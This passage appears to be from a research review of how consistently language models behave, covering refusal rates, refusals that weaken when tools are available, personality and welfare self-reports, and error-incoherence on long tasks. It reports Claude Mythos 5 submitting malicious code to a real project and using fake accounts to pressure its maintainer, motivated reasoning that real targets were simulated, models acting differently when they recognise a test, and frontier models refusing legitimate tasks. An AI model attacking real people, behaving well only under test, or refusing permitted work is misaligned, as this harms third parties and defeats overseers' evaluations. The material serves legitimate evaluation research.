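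Refusing more often didn't make a model more stable. Qwen3-8B refused 92.5% of the time and its predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B, 81.3%, but their average agreement was the same. Gemma 3 12B refused least often, at 78.5%, and was the most stable of the four. The subject of the request mattered more. Almost 90% of requests about copyrighted text fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, compared with none of those about self-harm. This fits Mikaelson and colleagues' risk experiments, which suggest that models answer consistently when one rule clearly applies. The four models are too close in size to reveal an effect of scale.

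Earlier conversation can also change a refusal. Kondrup and colleagues put simulated conversations before harmful requests, hinting at the user's first language, education, manner or insurance status. Depending on the model and the hint, 2.5–12.5% of answers that had passed the safety test then failed it. The rate reached at least 17% on medical questions, so refusals were steadier than medical answers. The safety figures are in some doubt, though, because an automatic check confirmed the original task was unchanged for only 35% of the altered safety requests, partly because the checking model refused to process the material.

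### The same request in chat and with tools

Models refuse harmful requests much less reliably when they can use tools, which are functions that a model can call to do something outside the conversation, such as sending an email or transferring money. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in three settings. In chat, the model had no tools and had to answer in words. In an intermediate setting, it could see the relevant tools but was still told to answer in words. In the full agent setting, it was told to act.

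Three families supplied two sizes each. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |

These six models looked about equally safe in chat, but when they could take actions, their refusal rates ranged from under 10% to 78%. The larger Llama model kept far more of its refusals than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen and Gemma models kept fewer than their smaller counterparts. Size therefore had no consistent effect among these models, even within the same family.

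Part of the apparent decline in the larger Qwen and Gemma models could reflect their greater skill at calling tools. In the tool settings, the researchers counted a model as complying if it called the relevant tool, so a small model that attempted the harmful task but got the call wrong might have been counted as refusing.

Models refused less often when tools were available, even without instructions to use them. A system prompt encouraging tool use made little difference when no tools were available. Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in both settings using the models' internal activations, but with tools available, those activations had to indicate considerably more harm before the model refused. Refusals were also less robust to adversarial pressure in the tool setting than in chat.

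*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that had refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe tool call when given a matching request and tools. The rate was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Cohere's Command R 7B. These rates don't follow size either. The lowest rates call for some caution, because rerunning the same chat request would occasionally have changed the verdict too. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording wasn't identical.

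Adding explicit safety reminders to a neutral system prompt lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but barely changed it for Mistral-7B (25% to 23%). The three models with large drops are also the three largest. With only one model per family, this could be a coincidence, but it is plausible that larger models follow instructions more closely. If so, their behavior depends more on context, which is desirable in this case.

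The same weakness appears in models that work with images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that both open and proprietary models more often failed to refuse when they used tools. The paper attributes this partly to the original request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the request again before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

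### Restraint and inaction

Command R's low rate of unsafe tool calls isn't good evidence of restraint, because not calling a tool counts as safe and the model usually didn't call one, even when the request was harmless. It called tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Harmless requests are what separate a steady policy from blanket refusal. One simple measure is

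$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones in every context. A second model refuses 90% of harmful requests in chat and 80% when it has tools, and 5% of harmless requests in both. The first model's D, its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its rate on harmless ones, stays at 0.05, while the second's falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The second model is less stable, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests much better in both contexts.

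Frontier models can also refuse too much. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But two Claude models often refused one kind of legitimate task. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the lack of sabotage on such tasks is little evidence of what the model would do if it accepted them. Extreme refusal rates can also be unstable. Claude Opus 5.5 almost stopped refusing when the options changed order.

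### Attacks on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models' hacking skills after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off their cyber safeguards. Models acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

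During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters. If it believed this, telling it that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They paused the replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They put this information in the summary of the model's earlier work that software periodically creates during long tasks. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

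After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. The rate fell, to 3 runs out of 25, only when they also added a section telling it not to attack.

The attack rate was thus extremely stable across contexts, but this stability doesn't count as context-invariance, because learning that the target is a real person is a very good reason to act differently. On a questionnaire, the model would have appeared to respond sensibly to that evidence, but its conduct hardly changed. Its conduct did change in response to an explicit prohibition, which suggests that an instruction about the task affected it more than a fact about who would be hurt.

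Six of the seven models in the replays, including Mythos 5, often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said attacking would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

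Asking a model about harm may change its answer by bringing the subject up. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered a question it could have answered correctly.

Inattention can't explain every case, though, because Mythos 5 often did consider whether the maintainer was real and reached the wrong answer through bad arguments. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All of the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in every model, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.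 The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards completing tasks. This is a guess, because they had no access to the details of that training.

### Attack rates across generations

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour occurred in only one situation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

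| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each OpenAI release. Among Anthropic's models, it peaked with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more restrained.

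A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint, either. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. For the other five models, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may therefore have more in common with Command R's inaction than with Opus 5.5's rate of zero. If a lack of ability held GPT-5.5 back, a more capable successor with the same disposition would attack more often. This could explain part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

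### Models that recognise a test

Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct and not its skill, in only 2% of runs. The more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. OpenAI's models increasingly concluded that their tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 said so in fewer than 10% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24% and GPT-6 Astra in 89%. These comparisons can't show whether size itself makes a model better at recognising tests, because they are between generations of models whose sizes the developers don't publish.

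A model that thinks it is in an alignment test may behave better than usual, which would make the measured attack rate too low, while one that thinks its target is fake may attack more freely, which would make the rate too high. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because of the second possibility.

A simple formula shows how much recognition could matter. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises an alignment test, a its attack rate in those runs, and b its attack rate in the others:

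$$\text{measured rate} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot b$$

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of runs as tests in one evaluation and 80% in another, its measured attack rates are 48% and 12%, and it looks unstable. If it recognises every run in both, both rates are 0% and it looks perfectly stable, even though it would still attack 60% of the time outside tests.

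Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement after Mythos 5 to better alignment. But according to the formula, if the underlying rate had stayed at 60%, Mythos 5.1 would have needed to recognise 99.5% of its test runs to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. That would be difficult, so some of the improvement is probably real.

Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 60% of runs, even though it could recognise a test in nearly half of cases.

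A model's belief that its surroundings are fake is also a poor reason to dismiss its behaviour. Anthropic found four earlier incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its environment as simulated.

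## Personality scores and self-description

Larger models answer personality questionnaires more consistently, and newer models describe themselves more consistently when an interviewer tries to lead them. This consistency is weaker evidence of stable dispositions than it seems, because a model's self-description barely predicts how that model behaves.

### Rating 71 statements

A personality questionnaire asks people to rate how well statements describe them. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave models two standard questionnaires in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a manipulative attitude to other people. The prompt told the model that it was taking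 part in a psychological evaluation and had to reply with a single digit, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A trait's score is the average rating over its statements, after reversing the ratings of statements that describe the opposite of the trait, so a 2 for "Is relaxed, handles stress well" counts as a 4 for neuroticism.

Variation in these answers shows how consistently a model rates itself, not how accurately. Some statements make little sense for a language model, so Tosato and colleagues wrote adapted versions, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as they had with the original statements, so ill-fitting statements probably aren't the main cause of the variation.

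In the main test, called PERSIST, the models rated the statements one at a time in a single long conversation, which the researchers repeated with the statements in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0, so any change in an answer was probably due to the earlier questions and answers. PERSIST therefore measures sensitivity to earlier conversation, but only to earlier parts of the same questionnaire. Further tests used 100 paraphrases of each statement and several personas. Across all the tests, the researchers collected over two million responses from models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters.

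For each statement, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers across the 250 runs. It was clearly lower in larger models (p < 0.001), but they report that it stayed above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden changes in behaviour, but three times 0.3 is less than one step on the scale. Answers to some statements could vary more, though, because the average would also be 0.3 if a third of the statements had a standard deviation of 0.9 and the rest never varied.

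The size comparison covers 23 models, only one of which, Llama 3.1 405B, has more than 400 billion parameters. The researchers tested the larger DeepSeek models only in a separate experiment on reasoning, at a temperature of 0.6, which adds random variation from sampling.

### History, paraphrases and personas

Keeping the earlier conversation, rather than asking each question separately, made answers much more variable in models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in models above that size. The main size trend comes from tests that kept the conversation, so it may largely reflect how well models handle earlier text and could be weaker when questions are asked separately.

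Paraphrasing had the opposite pattern. It added significant variation, beyond that from reordering, only in the models above 50 billion parameters. Smaller models' answers may already vary so much with question order that new wording adds little.

The larger group has only four models: Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B. With four models, the signed-rank test the researchers used can't give a p-value below 0.125. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of history, so they must have counted individual questions as separate observations. The result is good evidence about these four models but not about large models in general.

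Personas changed the scores substantially. Models given an antisocial or schizophrenia persona scored lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, while models playing a Buddhist monk or a teacher scored lower on negative traits. The instructions asked for these changes, so the effect on variability is more informative. Models answered more consistently as the monk or the teacher than as the default assistant, and less consistently with the schizophrenia persona. The antisocial persona did not significantly affect consistency.

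### The claim about architecture

Tosato and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Variation falls as size increases among models of broadly similar architecture, and a short persona instruction can reduce it within a single model. To attribute the variation to architecture, they would need to compare different architectures or show that the decline levels off well above zero. They have only one model above 400 billion parameters, which is too few to show a levelling off.

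Post-training also reduces variation in models' answers to personality questions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six small base models with their assistant versions, asking each question 27 times across different system prompts and temperatures. The assistant versions' Big Five answers varied 40% less.

But the falling trend may also overstate how much steadier larger models are. As size increased, the models' average answers moved towards the ends of the scale, and an answer already at 5 can't go higher. Tosato and colleagues raise this possibility. The effect could be large. Suppose a model's inclination on a statement varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model rounds it to the nearest available answer. If the inclination centres on 4, the answers have a standard deviation of about 0.57. If it centres on 5.5, beyond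 the end of the scale, the model answers 5 in 98% of runs and the standard deviation falls to 0.15, even though context affects the inclination just as much.

Researchers could check this by comparing small and large models only on statements where their average answers are similar. If the larger models still varied less on those statements, the ceiling couldn't explain the difference.

### Characters that drift together

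Two years earlier, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested in *Stick to your Role!* whether an unrelated conversation changes the values a model expresses. They had 21 models play real people or characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's books. Each model held a short conversation about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, then filled in a questionnaire on ten values.

Their main measure, rank-order stability, is how consistently the characters keep the same order on a given value across conversation topics. If, after a conversation about chess, Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than Frodo, and Frodo higher than Sauron, the same should hold after a conversation about jokes. The researchers correlated the orders for every pair of topics and averaged the results over the ten values. A score of 1 means the order never changes, and 0 means the order after one topic doesn't help predict the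 order after another.

The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Studies of humans had found 0.57 for children from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults from age 20 to 28. The models were clearly worse than people at keeping characters distinct, even though the people had years to change and the models only had a different topic.

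The models were more stable when they played no character, with Mixtral's order of the ten values correlating at 0.84 between topics. When Mixtral did play characters, lengthening the conversation from 3 to 43 messages cut rank-order stability from 0.42 to about 0.16 because the characters drifted towards a similar profile. Each character's own order of values remained fairly stable across topics. The models' low stability compared with humans is therefore better evidence about role-play than about the default assistant.

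The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama-2 and Phi. Stability rose with size among the Qwen models, but the larger ones had also trained on more text. The Llama-2 models are a better test of size because they all trained on the same two trillion tokens. Their stability stayed mostly low from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three Mistral models of the same size differed widely in stability. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training data matters more than parameter count, but draw no firm conclusion about size.

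### Consistency copied from earlier answers

Earlier answers can make later ones more consistent simply by giving the model a pattern to follow. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test, either asking each question separately or keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They tried three versions each of the temperature, option wording, option order, instructions and item wording. The table shows how often the three versions produced identical answers, averaged over the five kinds of change.

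| Model | Questions asked separately | Earlier answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.8% | 53.5% |

As in PERSIST, keeping the conversation history made the small model slightly less consistent and the larger ones more consistent. But nearly all of the improvement was in the 70-billion-parameter model, which comes from a later release, so size can't be the whole explanation.

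Sandhan and colleagues also falsified the history, replacing every earlier answer with "neither accurate nor inaccurate". Models normally chose this option for only two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Some models therefore largely copy their previous answers, and the GPT models do so less.

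Consistency within a conversation also does not guarantee the same personality elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo resisted the false history best, but their personality scores changed the most between the two ways of asking.

### Accounts of consciousness

Models' accounts of their own experience depend heavily on the prompt. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models prompts that directed them to attend to their own processing but did not mention consciousness. The models then frequently described subjective experience, whereas most denied having it when asked directly. The paper suggests that direct questions trigger disclaimers learned in post-training.

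The self-referential prompts also make the answers less repeatable. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) collected 30 independent answers to each question and compared their central claims. Answers after a self-referential prompt varied more than answers to factual questions or to questions that nobody can settle, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the variation.

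In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the open model OLMo described itself in three incompatible ways depending on the framing. A formatting instruction unrelated to consciousness reversed a third of its verdicts on the subject. Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about consciousness, but OLMo's developers hadn't trained it to do so. If Claude describes itself more consistently, the reason might therefore be this training rather than greater insight into itself.

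### Anthropic's welfare interviews

Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 conduct about 50 interviews on each of 17 topics, such as Mythos Preview's lack of long-term memory and its lack of say in its training. The interviewer varied its persona, style and follow-up questions, and in some interviews it deliberately led Mythos Preview towards positive or negative answers.

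Later Claude generations were more consistent across interviews and less affected by leading interviewers. Another model rated the consistency of Mythos Preview's final statements above 8, the score for "highly consistent". Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, conducted 259 interviews of its own and also found Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4.

Part of this consistency may come from hedging, since a model that always hedges will sound similar from one interview to the next. Mythos Preview expressed great uncertainty about its moral status in all of Anthropic's interviews, and such qualifications made up much of each final statement. Its more specific answers were less stable. In three longer interviews with extensive background material, it gave estimates from 5% to 40% for the probability that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. According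 to Eleos, it said it was uncertain when asked whether it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified "yes" if pressed.

A separate test shows how a model can be stable under rewording but sensitive to framing. Anthropic asked models to choose between a change that would benefit the model, such as the ability to end conversations, and a small act of helpfulness, such as saving a user a few hours. It put each choice to the model 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Only 8% of Mythos Preview's answers differed from its usual answer to the same question, and recent models were generally the most consistent. But the share of choices in favour of the model's own welfare changed a lot with the introduction to the question:

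| Model | Neutral | "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team" | Note that training may lead models to undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |

(Anthropic's text swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview in one place. The order here matches its main result and the other models.)

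The framing moved Mythos Preview's answers by 32 percentage points and Sonnet 4.6's by 17. The note about training contains an argument, so it could be a good reason for the model to answer differently. It is harder to see why the asker's identity should matter this much, unless the model takes it as a sign that its answer will have consequences.

Training could also produce the consistency directly. Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers about its circumstances with "This is a question I". Mythos Preview was less formulaic, and no five-word phrase appeared in more than 8% of its answers. But when Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's hedging to training data, it often found material about uncertainty over model consciousness. The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers welfare questions as if it had learned how to answer them, and warns that developers who measure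 self-reports may end up optimising them.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment is similar to that of other recent models. Users' experiences suggest less uniformity. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, different people encountered very different versions of Claude Opus 4.8, more so than with earlier models. This evidence is anecdotal, and the commentary attributes some of the difference to users' expectations, but ordinary conversations vary in more ways than Anthropic's interviews do.

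### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

A stable self-description would be better evidence of a stable disposition if it matched what the model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user objected, and compared the rate in each subject with the model's prediction. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% in every subject, so its self-description was perfectly stable but didn't help identify the subjects in which it would give in.

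Across all nine evaluations, the models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at only 0.04, or 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated more strongly with their behaviour, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35. The models seem to describe a typical AI assistant, adjusted in their own favour. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

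Larger models were not clearly better at this. Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium-sized models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four of the evaluations. The frontier models' correlations were only 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. A modest improvement is possible, but the gains that did appear came from predicting AI assistants in general.

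Han and colleagues' results look more favourable to large models. They checked whether the links between a model's self-reported traits and its behaviour ran in the same direction as in people, for example whether models that rated themselves more extraverted took more risks. Chance alone would give 50% agreement. Small Llama and Qwen models scored 43–50%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3-235B 82%, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. The test also measures resemblance to people more than self-knowledge, since a model whose self-reported traits predicted its behaviour perfectly, but in the opposite direction from people's, would score 0%.

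The link between self-description and behaviour was still weak when the questions were written for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding needless disclaimers. The 25 models answered reliably over 30 runs, but their scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

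Self-reports can even stay nearly constant while behaviour changes. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven recent models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of models playing people with severe symptoms rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while ratings by outside models fell by 3.5. The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports across separate conversations, partly because the personas differed so much.

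The link between self-report and behaviour may depend on context. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a detailed enough questionnaire predicted a model's behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do, when both were measured in the same session. When they were measured in separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) but remained for implicit bias and for how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The sycophancy self-report may have influenced the behaviour that followed it in the same conversation, much as earlier answers influenced later ones in CAPE.

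## Consistency over long reasoning and long tasks

Most of the tests so far asked for one short answer. On a long task a model takes many steps, each partly random, and an early slip can change everything after it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models reason or act, the larger the share of their errors that varies from run to run instead of repeating. It found no consistent trend with model size. The share of varying errors can rise even as a model becomes steadier, if its repeated errors fall faster than its varying ones.

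### The hot mess hypothesis

The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the paper. He suggested that intelligent machines might often be inconsistent and self-defeating, as humans are despite their intelligence. Much work on AI risk assumes instead that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal consistently.

His evidence was a survey of fifteen people. Four of them listed AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations, 60 in all. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

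These are opinions from a very small sample, and the question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A thermostat is more coherent than Google in the first sense because it has only one simple goal, but that doesn't mean Google undermines itself.

### Repeated and varying errors

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across runs, as when it always picks the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes between runs. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total:

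$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, so its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 40%. A better model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is much lower and its variance is half as large, but its error-incoherence is 67%.

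The measure has a simple meaning when each attempt either passes or fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single test, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. The table compares it with Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score, (2p − 1)².

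| Pass rate | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.81 |

A model that improves from 50% to 95% becomes much more consistent on one measure and much more incoherent on the other, although both measures use the same runs.

Error-incoherence, measured across many equally weighted tests, is the chance that a model that failed a test would pass it on a rerun. A model that fails the same 5 tests out of 100 every time scores 0%, while one with a 5% chance of failing each test scores 95%. Both models pass 95% of the time, so the measure adds information beyond accuracy, but only about the failures.

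### Longer runs

The experiments used reasoning models from 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (real software bugs, with automatic tests of each fix) and a set of AI safety questions. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times.

On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three runs each, so the variance reflects both sensitivity to context and sampling noise. On SWE-bench and the safety questions, the researchers repeated the same prompt, so those results concern sampling stability.

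Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or, on SWE-bench, took more actions. But models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence and nearly the same accuracy.

That comparison controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes answers less consistent. A model may reason longer because it is already wavering between answers. Some questions may also have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can support.

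Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, though they didn't test a mechanism. A simple accumulation of independent slips wouldn't be enough. Suppose each of n steps adds the same systematic error b and an independent random error with variance s². The squared bias grows to n²b² and the variance only to ns², which gives

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + nb^2}$$

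This share falls as the run gets longer. With b = 0.1 and s = 1, it is 99% after one step and 50% after a hundred. It rises only if random slips compound (for example, a wrong guess about a bug determines which files the model reads next) or if the model corrects its systematic errors along the way.

Rabanser and colleagues' results also suggest that more capable models aren't automatically more consistent on longer tasks. The study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the model's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved more.

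### Larger models

To test the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. The larger models still made fewer errors in every group.

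Results on GPQA were similar. Larger Gemma 3 models from Google also tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions, though Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than parameter count did.

The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in a toy experiment. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and each took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Variance's share of the remaining error rose because bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger.

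The networks ran at temperature 0, so the variation came from their starting points, not from random sampling. This makes it more like sensitivity to context than noise. But the task has a single correct end point, and even the largest network is tiny by the standards of language models.

With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original value, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. In the earlier example of a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.025 and error-incoherence from 67% to 33%. A model that acts in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

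### Criticism and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that "incoherence" suggests aimless behaviour, while the ratio measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be rated almost completely incoherent despite making hardly any errors, and a broken model would be rated perfectly coherent if it gave the same wrong answer to everything.

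The critique also disputes the paper's emphasis on larger models becoming less coherent. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons by intelligence or size show a robust increase in incoherence. But those two are the opinion survey and the toy experiment, which don't measure how a language model behaves. The results for language models were mixed.

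A third objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small network that stalls halfway down the bowl has a large bias, but it isn't pursuing a different goal. Larger networks have less bias because they are better at the task, which is little evidence of whether a very capable model would pursue the right goal. The researcher answered that trends in small systems have often continued in large ones, and are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of studying small systems, but it doesn't answer the objection.

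In one reply to the criticism, the research team proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency" and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, David Johnston argues for the measure better than the "Hot Mess" paper does. He reasons that if a system became highly capable while its goals were still wrong, it should fail the same way each time, because it would be able to achieve those goals. Failures that are mostly variance would therefore be evidence against this scenario.

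The argument works only if the tests would reveal the wrong goal. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would show just ordinary slips during testing. A model can also vary its behaviour to serve a fixed goal, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does by choosing at random.

### From exam mistakes to values

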